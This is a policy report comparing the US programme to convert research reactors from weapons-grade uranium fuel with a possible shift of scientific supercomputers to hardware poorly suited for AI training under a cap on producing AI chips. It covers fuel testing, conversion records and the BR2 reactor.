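# Converting research reactors from highly enriched uranium as a model for scientific computing under AI chip limits

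## Research reactors, AI chips and the comparison between them

A research reactor is a nuclear reactor that a university, laboratory or company runs to produce neutrons rather than electricity. From the late 1950s, many of these reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb. In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert them to less enriched uranium, which cannot, while trying to keep their experiments going. Scientific computing may one day face a similar problem. Many of the machines that simulate the climate or the inside of a star now use the same kinds of chip that companies use to train the most capable AI systems, so a limit on making those chips would also affect scientists. They might be able to move to hardware that does their work well but trains AI badly. The reactor programme has decades of experience with a roughly similar exchange, though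 how much of that experience applies to computing depends on how closely the two cases match.

### What research reactors are for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts about 220 research reactors operating in 53 countries. They are small. The World Nuclear Association's *Research Reactors*, which counts about 250, puts their total power at a little over 3,000 megawatts, roughly the heat output of one large power-station reactor.

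Users of research reactors care mostly about neutron flux, the number of neutrons that cross a unit of area each second. Any working reactor is adequate for training operators, and a low-powered one can identify the trace elements in a rock or a piece of pottery by making them briefly radioactive and measuring the gamma rays they emit. Medical isotopes require a higher flux because they decay within hours or days, so producers have to make them quickly. The US National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) gives a figure of about 10^14 neutrons per square centimetre per second. Californium-252, which operators use to start up nuclear reactors, requires about ten times that flux because a nucleus must capture several neutrons in rapid succession. At the time of the report, only two reactors in the world were making it, one at Oak Ridge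 in Tennessee and one at Dimitrovgrad in Russia.

High flux also shortens experiments. A steel part may have to last 60 years in a power reactor, and even at 20 times the normal flux, testing it for that lifetime takes three years. In neutron scattering, physicists fire a beam through a sample to learn how its atoms are arranged and how they move. The signal grows with both the strength of the beam and the amount of material in the sample, so work on magnetic layers a few nanometres thick needs the strongest sources. High-performance research reactors, which have compact cores and very high flux, do this demanding work and would be the first affected by a weaker fuel.

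### How weapons-usable fuel got into civilian reactors

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that slow neutrons can split. Enrichment means both the share of that isotope and the industrial process that raises it. Uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and anything below that is low-enriched uranium (LEU). More uranium-235 in the same volume lets a designer build a smaller core with a higher power density, and so a higher flux. The other way to achieve this is to raise the uranium density by packing more uranium of any enrichment into each cubic centimetre of fuel. In the 1950s that would have required spending money to develop new fuels, while HEU was available.

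The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, produced 200 watts at most. Within 20 years the neutron flux of research reactors had risen by nearly nine orders of magnitude, and the National Academies credit highly enriched uranium with much of the rise. Flux levelled off in the mid-1960s at around 10^15 neutrons per square centimetre per second, because beyond a certain power density no cooling system could carry the heat away.

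The US Atomic Energy Commission introduced the 20% enrichment line in 1954. When American officials first offered research reactors to other countries, at a conference in Geneva in 1955, they offered fuel enriched to 20%. Reactors at home typically ran on weapons-grade uranium, enriched above 90%. In 1958 the United States started exporting HEU as well, which the National Academies said "effectively" converted the foreign reactors from LEU to HEU, mainly for better performance. In that sense, the 1978 programme was undoing an earlier conversion. The Soviet Union limited its exports to 80% enrichment.

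IAEA figures show that the number of reactors grew from 38 in 1955 to 324 in 1965 and 400 in 1975. By the early 1970s the United States was exporting an average of about 1,200 kilograms of HEU a year for reactors of all types, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Global Threat Reduction Initiative*. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out with 25 kilograms, and a year's exports were nearly fifty times that amount.

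Governments worried because whoever held the fuel could skip the hardest part of making a weapon. A bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium can sustain a chain reaction at about 50 kilograms, and an implosion design needs much less. Fresh fuel lacks the dangerous radioactivity that gives spent fuel some protection, and many of the sites holding it were small and poorly funded compared with military ones. A thief might steal it, or the government that owned the reactor might take it for a weapon.

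Iraq later tried the second route. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, it ordered its scientists to recover HEU from the internationally safeguarded fuel of its French- and Soviet-supplied research reactors. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* cites the IAEA's later judgement that the plan could have yielded around 25 kilograms, enough for one low-yield device by the end of 1991. Gulf War bombing disrupted the work.

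Critical mass falls steeply but smoothly as enrichment rises, with no sudden change at 20%. The case for a 20% threshold depends partly on plutonium, a second bomb material, which forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A 40-megawatt reactor running on natural uranium makes about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for at least one weapon. A similar reactor running on weapons-grade uranium makes less than 100 grams, but it needs about 30 kilograms of fresh HEU a year. The combined danger from uranium and plutonium is lowest at around 20% enrichment. LEU still carries some risk, because a state with an enrichment plant could quickly enrich it further.

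An international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which ran from 1978 to 1980, recommended reducing the enrichment of research reactor fuel to 20% or less. It counted over 150 research reactors of significant power running on highly enriched uranium (HEU) in more than 35 countries, according to a passage reprinted in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

### Scientific supercomputers and AI training

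A supercomputer is a large set of processors connected by a fast network to work on one problem. A typical scientific job divides the atmosphere or a block of metal, for example, into millions of cells and calculates in many small steps how each cell affects its neighbours. Rounding errors can build up over these steps, so many simulations use double precision (FP64), which stores each number in 64 bits.

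Frontier training, the training of the most capable general AI models, adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, by processing enormous amounts of data. Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Small rounding errors mostly do not matter, so developers use 16 bits or fewer per number and can perform far more operations per second. They train on AI accelerators, chips such as data-centre GPUs whose matrix units multiply small matrices very fast at low precision. One such chip, Nvidia's H100, has a nominal peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and analysts measure a cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents.

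The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, gives a rough idea of how far a machine leans toward high-precision or low-precision arithmetic. Its main test solves a huge system of equations in double precision. A second test reaches the same accuracy while doing much of the work at lower precision. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), from the June edition, reports that the top-ranked machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, ran the second test 3.6 times as fast as the first. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, ran it more than nine times as fast, and a SoftBank system in Japan with Nvidia's B200 chips ran it 24 times as fast. On a third test, meant to resemble the data-heavy patterns of real applications, LineShine reached 22 petaflops (22 thousand trillion operations a second), about 1% of its speed on the main test. Ranking first on the main test is therefore weak evidence of how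 much scientific work a machine can do.

Despite these differences, the two kinds of work now often run on the same chips. In June 2026, 277 of the 500 machines on the TOP500 list used accelerators, up from 255 six months before, and 169 of those had chips from Nvidia's Hopper or Ampere families. Eight of the top ten had accelerators. Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that Lux, a new US Department of Energy machine that entered the November list at number 14, uses AMD's Instinct MI355X. Scientists also increasingly want to use AI itself, and for that they need chips that run it well. The American Nuclear Society's *Research & Applications* (2026) describes the department's Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect supercomputers, laboratories and AI systems in one platform.

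LineShine is an awkward case because it has no accelerators. The Shenzhen centre built it while US export controls kept American GPUs out of reach, according to 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) takes its modest gain at lower precision as a sign that the design lacks dedicated low-precision hardware. But LineShine was still the fourth-fastest machine in the world on the mixed-precision test, and *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) notes that its processors support SME, a set of instructions for matrix arithmetic. Its lack of accelerators therefore does not establish that it could not train a large model.

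### What a cap on accelerators would mean

A cap on accelerator production would legally limit how many AI accelerators manufacturers may make in a given period, or the total computing capacity of those chips, in order to slow or limit frontier training. One government might impose it on companies in its jurisdiction, or several might agree to it by treaty. No government has imposed such a cap. Existing export controls restrict who may buy the chips but do not limit how many are made.

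Scientific machines would be a small part of what such a cap covered. El Capitan's 16.7 exaflops (16.7 billion billion operations a second) on the mixed-precision test is equivalent to about 17,000 H100s. This is an underestimate because measured speed is always lower than nominal speed, and the true figure may be two or three times higher. The research group Epoch AI, in an estimate cited by 翁, puts the world's installed AI computing at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. El Capitan, one of the largest scientific computers on Earth, is well under 1% of that total.

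The cap would still affect scientific computing, because laboratories buy chips from the same suppliers as AI companies. With output fixed, laboratories would be bidding against companies with far more money, unless some authority reserved a share for them. Chips may already be scarce for laboratories, even without a cap. TOP500 (2026) reports 27 new systems on its November 2026 list, by far the fewest ever recorded, and its organisers see growth moving to large AI clusters. The low number may reflect budgets and buying cycles as much as scarce chips, so it is weak evidence on its own.

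A government could exempt scientific machines from the limit, but that would leave a stock of frontier-capable chips with institutions it trusts, which is roughly what the exporters of HEU did. It could let laboratories keep such chips under inspection. Or it could convert the machines to different chips, as the reactor programme converted reactors to a different fuel.

### Matching the parts

Writers on AI policy have compared computing power with uranium before, and some have drafted treaty rules for computing power. The comparison here is narrower, between converting reactors and re-equipping scientific computing. In this report, "training-limited hardware" means the substitute hardware, which runs scientific codes well but trains frontier models slowly or at high cost.

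| Reactors | Computing | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | Scientific supercomputer | A reactor uses up its fuel; a supercomputer keeps its chips |
| Highly enriched uranium | Frontier-capable accelerators | One site's fuel may be enough for a bomb; frontier training takes many thousands of linked chips |
| Low-enriched uranium | Training-limited hardware | LEU needs an enrichment plant before it can go into a bomb; weak chips may only need more chips |
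| Neutron flux | Scientific output | Flux is a physical quantity; scientific output has no agreed unit |
| Uranium supplier | Chip supplier | Governments controlled the uranium; companies sell the chips, under government rules |

The first of these mismatches probably matters most for policy. A reactor that burns 30 kilograms of HEU a year depends on continued shipments, while a laboratory can keep using its accelerators after the supplier stops selling them. But laboratories replace supercomputers far more often than reactors, so a computing centre could convert simply by buying different hardware at its next replacement. The high-performance research reactors in the United States were close to 50 years old on average when the National Academies reviewed them.

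Flux also has to be interpreted carefully, because it measures what a reactor offers to science, while discoveries come later and depend on much else. The nearest equivalent in computing is speed on the codes that scientists run, which varies by code.

Whether the reactor record is any guide to computing then comes down to six questions.

- Is there a safe substitute? For reactors this meant a fuel below 20% that could still drive the core. For computing it means hardware that is fast at simulation and stays poor at training even when somebody buys a great deal of it.
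- Does the science survive? An average could hide a lot here. A teaching reactor can give up some flux and hardly notice, and a producer of californium cannot. Users of supercomputers may turn out to be just as unequal, with those who rely on AI methods the worst placed.
- Who can compel the change? A supplier can withhold fuel or chips, a regulator can refuse a licence, and a funder can attach conditions. Each of these needs someone on the other end who has no better option.
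- What does it cost, and who pays? The bill includes development and safety analysis for a reactor, or rewritten software for a computer, besides the price of the fuel or the chips.
- Who refuses? The operators with the most to lose may also be the ones with the most capable equipment, in which case a high count of conversions could leave much of the danger in place.
- Does the dividing line last? The critical mass of uranium at a given enrichment is the same today as it was in 1954. Chips and training methods change from year to year, and a machine that is too slow for frontier training under one method may be fast enough under the next.

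## Engineering tests: how low-enriched fuel came to do the work of weapons-grade fuel

When the American conversion programme began in 1978, no low-enriched fuel could run the most powerful research reactors at close to their existing flux. Engineers have spent much of the time since then developing fuels that can. The main evidence of their progress comes from irradiation tests, in which they put sample fuel into a working reactor and examine it afterwards.

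### The density arithmetic

The HEU in research reactor fuel is typically 93% uranium-235, and converted reactors use uranium enriched to 19.75%. Operators load the fuel in assemblies, which are bundles of plates or tubes handled as one unit. To keep the same amount of uranium-235 in an assembly, an engineer needs about 4.7 times as much uranium (93/19.75).

In practice that is not quite enough. The added uranium is nearly all uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons that could otherwise have caused fission, so the assembly needs extra uranium-235 to compensate. Other ingredients can absorb neutrons too (molybdenum captures about ten times as many slow neutrons as aluminium). Some operators also plan to raise the reactor's power after conversion to recover lost flux, which uses up uranium-235 faster. The National Academies estimate that these effects together multiply the uranium-235 needed by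 1.2 to 2.0, depending on the reactor. Replacing one kilogram of HEU therefore takes 5.6 to 9.4 kilograms of LEU.

A larger core would easily hold the extra uranium, but it would lower the flux and disturb the beam tubes and experiments right beside it. High-performance reactors also rely on water moving fast through narrow channels between the fuel plates, and operators have years of experience cooling that geometry safely. So designers usually keep the shape of the assembly and try to fit five to ten times as much uranium inside it.

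A fuel plate is a thin sandwich of fuel (the "meat") between two sheets of aluminium cladding. In dispersion fuel, the meat is a powdered uranium compound mixed into aluminium. To fit more uranium into a plate, an engineer can choose a denser compound, make the meat thicker, or use more powder, although plates are hard to roll once powder takes up more than 50 to 55% of the meat. The remaining option is to replace the mixture with a solid foil of uranium alloy, called monolithic fuel.

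The densest HEU fuel in common use in 1978 held 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. An LEU fuel needs 8.0 grams per cubic centimetre to hold as much uranium-235, or 9.6 grams with the smallest penalty included. The same calculation in reverse gives a rough estimate of the densest HEU fuel that each LEU fuel can replace.

| Low-enriched fuel | Highest uranium density (g/cm³) | Densest HEU fuel it could replace (g/cm³) | Reactors it suits |
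|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium aluminide in aluminium | 2.3 | 0.4 | Those with lightly loaded fuel |
| Uranium oxide in aluminium | 3.2 | 0.6 | Those with lightly loaded fuel |
| Uranium silicide in aluminium | 4.8 | 0.85 | Most medium-power reactors |
| Uranium-molybdenum in aluminium | About 8.5 | 1.5 | Most European high-performance reactors, if it passes its tests |
| Uranium-molybdenum foil | 15.9 | 2.8 | High-performance reactors generally, if it passes its tests |

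The third column is only a guide, because it assumes an unchanged plate and a penalty of 1.2. A thicker layer of meat would raise every figure in the column. Pure uranium metal has a density of about 19 grams per cubic centimetre, so the foil is already close to the highest uranium density any fuel could have.

### What a replacement fuel has to do

The American programme will convert a reactor only to a fuel that is qualified, commercially available and suitable. A fuel is qualified if the assembly has passed irradiation testing and a regulator could license it, and commercially available if a manufacturer will sell it. It is suitable if it lasts about as long as the old fuel, so that the operator does not need more assemblies each year, and if it meets the reactor's safety criteria without significantly harming the reactor's technical or economic performance.

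These criteria go back to the international fuel cycle study of 1978 to 1980, which ruled out any reduction in safety margins, and any loss of performance or rise in operating cost that was "more than marginal". The programme adopted them largely to get operators to cooperate. They leave much room for judgement, because the test is whether the reactor can "continue to meet its mission", and a training reactor can do that with much less flux than it started with.

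For any one reactor, the National Academies list nine steps:

1. Officials and the operator negotiate, and agree to consider conversion.
2. Engineers study whether it is feasible.
3. The operator or its government formally decides to convert.
4. Engineers complete the detailed operating and safety analyses.
5. The regulator reviews them.
6. The operator answers the regulator's questions.
7. The regulator grants a licence.
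8. A manufacturer makes the fuel.
9. The operator loads it.

All of this generally takes less than nine years if a suitable fuel already exists. If it doesn't, somebody has to develop one first, and a single irradiation experiment takes two to four years. Preparing the samples takes up to a year. They then spend six months to a year in the reactor, often longer, and another six to nine months cooling before anyone can examine them. More money does little to speed this up, because the samples have to absorb a certain number of neutrons and then lose a certain amount of radioactivity. After the last experiment, a regulator may need another one to three years.

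### Aluminide, oxide and silicide

The programme started with the three fuels that research reactors mainly used in 1978: uranium aluminide, developed in Idaho in the 1960s; uranium oxide, which came from Oak Ridge; and the uranium-zirconium hydride of TRIGA reactors, a small and very common design sold by General Atomics. Engineers packed more uranium into each fuel and tested the result. They qualified low-enriched aluminide at up to 2.3 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, oxide at up to 3.2, and TRIGA fuel at up to 3.7, up from 0.5. General Atomics had begun work on the denser TRIGA fuel before 1978.

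The programme's own main invention was uranium silicide, which it qualified at 4.8 grams per cubic centimetre. It came through many irradiation tests in several countries, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission formally approved it. Operators used it to convert Japan's materials testing reactor in 1994, OSIRIS in France in 1997, the High Flux Reactor in the Netherlands in 2006, SAFARI in South Africa in 2009 and MARIA in Poland in 2012. These were working facilities with heavy programmes of materials testing and isotope production, so silicide did much more than convert teaching reactors. (It also had an unintended use. The designers of FRM II in Munich combined silicide with highly enriched uranium to get a very compact new core.)

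Russian engineers followed a similar course for reactors the Soviet Union had built abroad. In the National Research Council's *Progress, Challenges, and Opportunities for Converting U.S. and Russian Research Reactors* (2012), Cherepnin, of the design institute NIKIET, describes fuels of uranium dioxide in aluminium at 2.5 to 3.0 grams per cubic centimetre. Factories could make these fuels with the equipment they already used for HEU fuel. The fuels went to reactors in Hungary, Vietnam, the Czech Republic, Uzbekistan and elsewhere.

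### Uranium-molybdenum

By the late 1990s, most of the reactors that could not switch to silicide fuel without severe losses were high-performance ones. Engineers estimated that these reactors needed fuel with 6.5 to 8.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, and later raised the figure to about 9 for most of the American ones. They chose alloys of uranium and molybdenum. Uranium metal is very dense, but only one of its crystal forms is stable under irradiation, and adding a few per cent of molybdenum keeps it in that form. Argonne National Laboratory (2000), which ran the American fuel work, announced that a new fuel would "soon" allow almost every research reactor in the world to convert.

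Early results supported the optimism. Argonne had irradiated small test plates without trouble. In a test called IRIS-1, the French atomic energy commission irradiated full-sized plates in OSIRIS, and the plates thickened by only about 70 micrometres. Then, in 2003, two more tests on full-sized plates failed, IRIS-2 in OSIRIS and FUTURE in Belgium's BR2. The plates bulged suddenly in places, like pillows, before they reached 2.5 × 10^21 fissions per cubic centimetre of fuel. A bulging plate can obstruct its cooling water, and if it then breaks open, it contaminates the reactor.

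Investigators found that the uranium-molybdenum particles had reacted with the aluminium around them, and that large voids had formed and weakened the fuel meat. They re-examined small plates from one of Argonne's earlier experiments and saw the same process in its first stages, but those plates had been too small to bulge. IRIS-1 had run at a lower power density, 12 kilowatts per cubic centimetre against 20 and 30 in the tests that failed. It had also benefited by chance from ground powder, the only kind available at the time, whose jagged particles held the meat together better than the smooth spheres in the later plates. Nobody could have used ground powder in production, because the alloy is too ductile to grind on an industrial scale.

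This episode is probably the part of the fuel record most useful for thinking about chips. The fuel had passed two sets of tests, but both missed a fault that appeared only at full size and high power. Similarly, a test of how slowly one chip trains a small model might reveal little about how ten thousand chips would train a large model.

Engineers tried adding silicon to the aluminium, to slow the reaction, and coating the particles with silicon or zirconium nitride, to keep the two metals apart. In tests called IRIS-3, E-FUTURE and SELENIUM, the improved plates lasted to about 4.5 × 10^21 fissions per cubic centimetre, when about 60% of the uranium-235 was gone. Slightly beyond that, they began to swell rapidly again. The reaction with aluminium can't have been the cause this time, because coated particles with hardly any reaction layer swelled too. The leading explanation in 2016 was that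 the alloy itself was recrystallising. To cover all of Europe's high-performance reactors, a fuel had to be tested to 6.8 × 10^21, and the results so far were good enough for only one of them, the RHF in Grenoble.

The United States chose the foil instead because it wanted one fuel for all its high-performance reactors, and dispersed powder could never be dense enough for every one of them. In the first small test plates, the aluminium cladding peeled away from the foil. A thin layer of zirconium between the two stopped this, and later plates survived to roughly the point where all the uranium-235 in low-enriched fuel would be used up. By 2016 the larger difficulty was manufacturing. Workers have to clad an ingot in zirconium, seal it in a steel can, roll it hot and then cold, cut it, enclose it in aluminium and bond the layers under heat and pressure. A designer who wants less uranium in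 one part of the core has to make the foil thinner, because it can't be diluted.

The National Academies estimated in 2016 that converting all the high-performance reactors to either form of the alloy would take 15 to 20 years. Progress since then has been slow. World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026) describes the first two full-size foil plates for the Munich reactor, made by the French company Framatome from depleted uranium to demonstrate the manufacturing process. A test assembly with low-enriched uranium is due to be irradiated in 2028.

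### Flux, core life and isotopes after conversion

A fuel can survive in a reactor and still leave scientists with fewer neutrons. The broadest figures come from a survey of operators that Kevin Alldred and Nigel Mote presented in 2008, summarised in *The Effect of Research Reactor Conversion on Reactor Productivity* (Dalnoki-Veress, 2012). After conversion, neutron flux fell at 37% of the reactors, stayed the same at 44% and rose at 19%.

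Measurements at individual reactors show how wide that range is. Oregon State University converted its TRIGA reactor from 70% to 20% enriched fuel in September 2008. Keller and Reese, who work there, found that the flux of thermal (slow) neutrons dropped by about 30%, while the flux of faster neutrons rose slightly. An experiment that depends on slow neutrons would need to run roughly 40% longer to collect the same number of them. By the programme's standards, the conversion was still successful. Keller, Hartman and colleagues report that their calculations agreed very well with the measurements.

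The Rhode Island Nuclear Science Center, which converted in 1993, had the opposite experience. *Thermal neutron measurements of the Rhode Island Nuclear Science Center reactor* (1995) reports higher thermal flux in both the beam ports and the sample irradiation positions. Tehan, the centre's director, attributed the gain to a smaller core, which leaks more neutrons to the places where people use them. The staff had also added beryllium to reflect neutrons back. These improvements came from the redesign, which might have helped the old fuel as much or more. Conversion prompted the centre to redesign a core that it might otherwise have left alone.

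Something similar happened at the Portuguese Research Reactor, which moved to silicide in 2007. Its designers wanted ten years of operation from no more assemblies than before. They needed 17 assemblies with fuel meat of the original thickness, but only 13 when they made it a tenth of a millimetre thicker. According to the National Research Council, they also moved some beryllium blocks, which raised the neutron flux at the positions that mattered most to experimenters. Other reactors needed bigger changes. Argonne National Laboratory's *Into Kazakhstan to convert a reactor* describes replacing fuel made of five concentric tubes with a new design of eight. Tashkent's 10-megawatt reactor converted in stages, going from 90% to 36% enrichment in 1998–99 and to 19.7% in 2008–09, its operators told the European Nuclear Society.

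Besides lowering flux, conversion can shorten the time a core runs before it needs new fuel. Cherepnin gives flux losses of up to about 15% for Russian-designed reactors, along with shorter intervals between refuellings. The NRAD reactor in Idaho, which takes neutron radiographs, kept the same number of fuel elements, 60, but had much less excess reactivity after conversion. Excess reactivity is the margin that lets a core keep running as its fuel burns up. *NRAD HEU to LEU Conversion* (2024) gives that margin at full power as $0.93 before conversion and $0.17 after (reactor physicists measure reactivity in units called dollars).

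Predictions sometimes failed as well, even for a small reactor of a well-understood type. Calculations for the University of Wisconsin's one-megawatt reactor showed that a straight swap of fuel would produce a core the control rods could not shut down, so the staff removed two assemblies and accepted a slightly shorter core life. When they started the reactor in 2009, it was much less reactive than they had calculated, and two years later they still couldn't fully explain why, according to the National Academies' *Reactor Conversion Case Studies*.

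The effect of lower flux on scientific output is harder to establish. Dalnoki-Veress counted publications from 12 reactors in the three years before and after conversion, leaving out papers about the conversion itself, and found no significant difference. He also questioned the managers of recently converted reactors, about half of whom replied. Most saw no significant change in isotope production or trace-element analysis. The one manager who reported a big improvement in isotope production had changed the production method and run the reactor more often. These results are reassuring about ordinary reactors but are weak evidence about demanding ones because, as Dalnoki-Veress points out, the sample was small and mostly low-flux. Papers can also appear years after the experiments they report, so a three-year window might miss a real decline.

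The evidence is better for medical isotopes. The NNSA, the US agency that now runs the conversion programme, counts six research reactors with a major role in making molybdenum-99, the most widely used medical isotope, and five of the six now run on low-enriched fuel. Users of neutron beams have more reason to worry. In *Impact on Safety of the Conversion of the NIST Research Reactor*, Diamond, Baek and colleagues designed a low-enriched core for an American beam reactor. The core keeps the reactor's refuelling schedule, but they expect the added uranium-238 to reduce the flux in the beam tubes.

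### Belgium's BR2

BR2, a 100-megawatt reactor belonging to SCK CEN, Belgium's nuclear research centre, is the molybdenum-99 producer that still uses HEU. It has operated at Mol since 1963. Argonne has worked on its conversion for a decade, with more than a dozen specialists. AZoM's *Enhancing Global Nuclear Security Through Advanced Research Reactor Fuel Conversion* (2026) reproduces Argonne's account. BR2 makes about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, which decays into the technetium-99m that hospitals use to diagnose heart disease and cancer. It also makes isotopes for treating cancer, turns silicon into semiconductor material for electric vehicles and wind turbines, and tests materials and fuels for other reactors.

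BR2 does all this by rearranging its core, a block of 79 beryllium prisms, each with a channel down the middle. *Steady-State Thermal-Hydraulics Analyses for the Conversion of the BR2 Reactor to LEU* explains that any channel can hold a fuel assembly, a control rod, an experiment or a plug. The reactor runs for seven 30-day cycles a year, and the operators can change the layout between cycles. For most reactors, an engineer can analyse one typical core and treat the others as small variations on it. For BR2, the team had to show that the new fuel was safe "across a wide range of uses", says Jeremy Licht, who manages Argonne's research reactor methods group. A supercomputing centre that runs hundreds of different codes would face much the same problem if it had to prove that substitute hardware could do its work.

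The choice of fuel for BR2 changed. In 2012 Dionne, Olson and colleagues, in *Steady-State Safety Basis and Performance Evaluation of the BR2 Core*, studied the reactor with dispersed uranium-molybdenum, the fuel that had bulged there nine years earlier. The European group developing that fuel kept a denser version of silicide as a backup, which BR2 is now converting to. In 2016 the National Academies thought silicide at 5.8 grams per cubic centimetre might be ready in five to ten years, sooner than the alloy. But by their rough estimate, BR2 would have needed that silicide to be enriched to about 22%, just over the limit. Lin, Rykhlevskii and colleagues, in *BR2 fuel element hydraulic analyses for reactor conversion*, mention minor changes to the shape of the fuel elements, which may have helped to reduce the enrichment needed.

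World Nuclear News' *Belgian research reactor tests high-performance LEU fuel* describes three phases of testing. Engineers first irradiated small samples at limited power, then full-sized plates at higher power. In 2023 they loaded three complete assemblies into BR2 and ran them under normal operating conditions for two cycles. This sequence guards against the mistake of the early uranium-molybdenum tests, because the last phase used the actual fuel at full size in the reactor it was meant for. Framatome then had to show that it could make the fuel. It delivered three assemblies of its own in April 2025, and they completed a representative series of cycles without any reported defect, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome to supply low-enriched fuel for Belgium's BR2 research reactor*.

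"We are aiming for 2026 to make the switch," SCK CEN's project leader, Jared Wight, said in *BR2 gets low enriched uranium fuel*. Instead, SCK CEN submitted the safety dossier to Belgium's Federal Agency for Nuclear Control that year. *SCK CEN Submits Safety Dossier For New Fuel* (Dalton, 2026) reported in April that the qualification tests were complete. SCK CEN is now seeking approval in 2027 and wants to begin converting the reactor soon afterwards, according to *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (gHale, 2026). A ten-yearly safety review will also decide whether the reactor can keep running.

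The tests are good evidence that the fuel will hold together, but weaker evidence about BR2's output, because three LEU assemblies in a core of HEU do not show what flux a full core of LEU will give. SCK CEN still has to calculate that. Its calculations are probably much better than the ones that went wrong at Wisconsin, and it has to satisfy the regulator on safety in any case, but hospitals will not know how much molybdenum-99 the converted reactor makes until it runs.

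If BR2 converts in 2027, it will be what SCK CEN calls the first high-performance reactor to do so, 49 years after the American programme began. The policy preceded the fuel for the hardest cases by decades, so a lack of proven substitute hardware when a chip cap began would not rule out converting scientific computing eventually. But laboratories would need hardware to use in the meantime. BR2 has kept running on American uranium enriched to 93%, using about 29 kilograms a year by the National Academies' figures. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (2026) dates the latest US export licence for that uranium to May 2023.

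## Programme records: reactors converted, money spent and dates missed

BR2 is among the last and hardest reactors to convert. Most reactors that no longer use HEU either closed or switched years ago to fuels already qualified for use. The conversion programme's counts, budgets and target dates are the main evidence of how that happened.

### From 1978 to the present office

In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada and the United States had provided. Frank von Hippel (2004), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Elimination of Highly-Enriched-Uranium From All Nuclear-Reactor Fuel Cycles*, traces the American conversion programme partly to that test. Argonne ran the programme, called Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors (RERTR), for the Department of Energy. At first it covered only foreign reactors that used American fuel, and its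 goal was to end HEU exports. By the mid-1980s its list had grown to about 70 reactors, 28 of them in the United States.

Political support was inconsistent. For fiscal year 1991 the Department of Energy asked Congress for $300,000, although the programme's engineers wanted $15 million over five years to finish developing denser fuels. Fuel development stopped from around 1990 until 1996, which set back work on the hardest reactors to convert by about six years.

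The Soviet Union quietly set up a similar programme in 1980 for the reactors it had exported. It first aimed to cut enrichment from 80% to 36%, and most of those reactors had switched by the time the country broke up. Uranium at 36% is still HEU, so these changes aren't counted as conversions, even though they made the fuel less useful for a bomb. American officials had considered a halfway step at 45% but almost never used it, because silicide fuel let many operators go straight below 20%. The Soviet programme adopted the 20% target in the late 1980s, then ran out of money to develop the fuel.

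After the attacks of September 2001, the American programme got more money and a wider scope. In 2004 the department merged RERTR with its fuel-return programmes to form the Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI). GTRI took on reactors that neither superpower had designed, and more of the world's critical assemblies, which are experimental cores that run at almost no power. A critical assembly uses up hardly any uranium, but it can hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms of it, only lightly irradiated. In 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin agreed that their countries would provide LEU for any research reactor of American or Russian design whose operator was willing to convert, and that the old HEU would go back to the country it came from (Pomper, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues, *The Final Stretch*, 2021). In practice the NNSA paid Russia to help with its share of the shipments.

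An NNSA office called Material Management and Minimization replaced GTRI in January 2015. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) names an Office of Nuclear Materials Removal and Minimization, which now seems to handle the removal work.

### Conversions and closures

The Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal year 2027, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, gives the newest official total: 111 research reactors and isotope production facilities had converted or closed by the end of September 2025. The previous year's request, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025), gave 109.

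Other totals are lower, mostly because they count fewer things. The IAEA figure of 71 covers only conversions. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* reports a further 28 closures and 72 reactors still using HEU. Argonne National Laboratory lists more than 70 conversions and nearly 30 confirmed closures, which together make about 100. The gap between that and 111 probably comes from the isotope facilities, later cut-off dates and a loose definition of a research reactor. For example, two of the closures that GTRI recorded in 2014 were the reactors that had driven a Russian icebreaker, the *Rossiya*.

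Nobody has a firm count of the reactors still to convert either. Pomper and colleagues found more than 80 in 2021. The IAEA's figure of 72 matches the number experts agreed on at a meeting in Vienna in July 2015, so it may be out of date.

Closures account for a large and growing part of the total. The National Academies' list of individual reactors shows 18 conversions and 6 closures under GTRI from 2004 to 2008, then 9 conversions and 17 closures from 2009 to 2014. (Their text gives 19 closures for the later period.) Over the eleven years, closures made up 23 of 50, or 46%. They are only 28 of 99 in the IAEA's figures, which go back to 1978, but that probably understates their share, because RERTR did not include closures in its totals. GTRI was the first to count them, which partly explains why the programme seems to speed up in 2004. Von Hippel estimated that about a hundred HEU reactors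 had already shut down by then, when the American programme had converted 31. On those figures, roughly three reactors had closed for each one converted, although some of the hundred may have shut before 1978.

Von Hippel argued that many more should close. The Department of Energy had identified 161 operating research reactors designed for HEU, and he judged that about a hundred were used so little that their owners should shut them instead of converting them. Closing a reactor that few people need saves the cost of conversion and loses little science, but it removes the danger only if somebody also takes the fuel away. Spent fuel can sit in a cooling pond for decades, and as its radioactivity fades it becomes easier to handle and therefore to steal. Pomper and colleagues want the IAEA to study how many research reactors the world will need in 10, 20 and 50 years, partly to learn which could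 close without harming science.

The National Academies concluded that "very few" of the closures resulted from any effort to reduce HEU. Owners shut reactors that had no mission left, cost too much or had become obsolete, in some cases because computer codes could now do their work. If nearly all the 23 closures from 2004 to 2014 would have happened anyway, the programme was responsible for at most about 27 of its 50 successes in those years.

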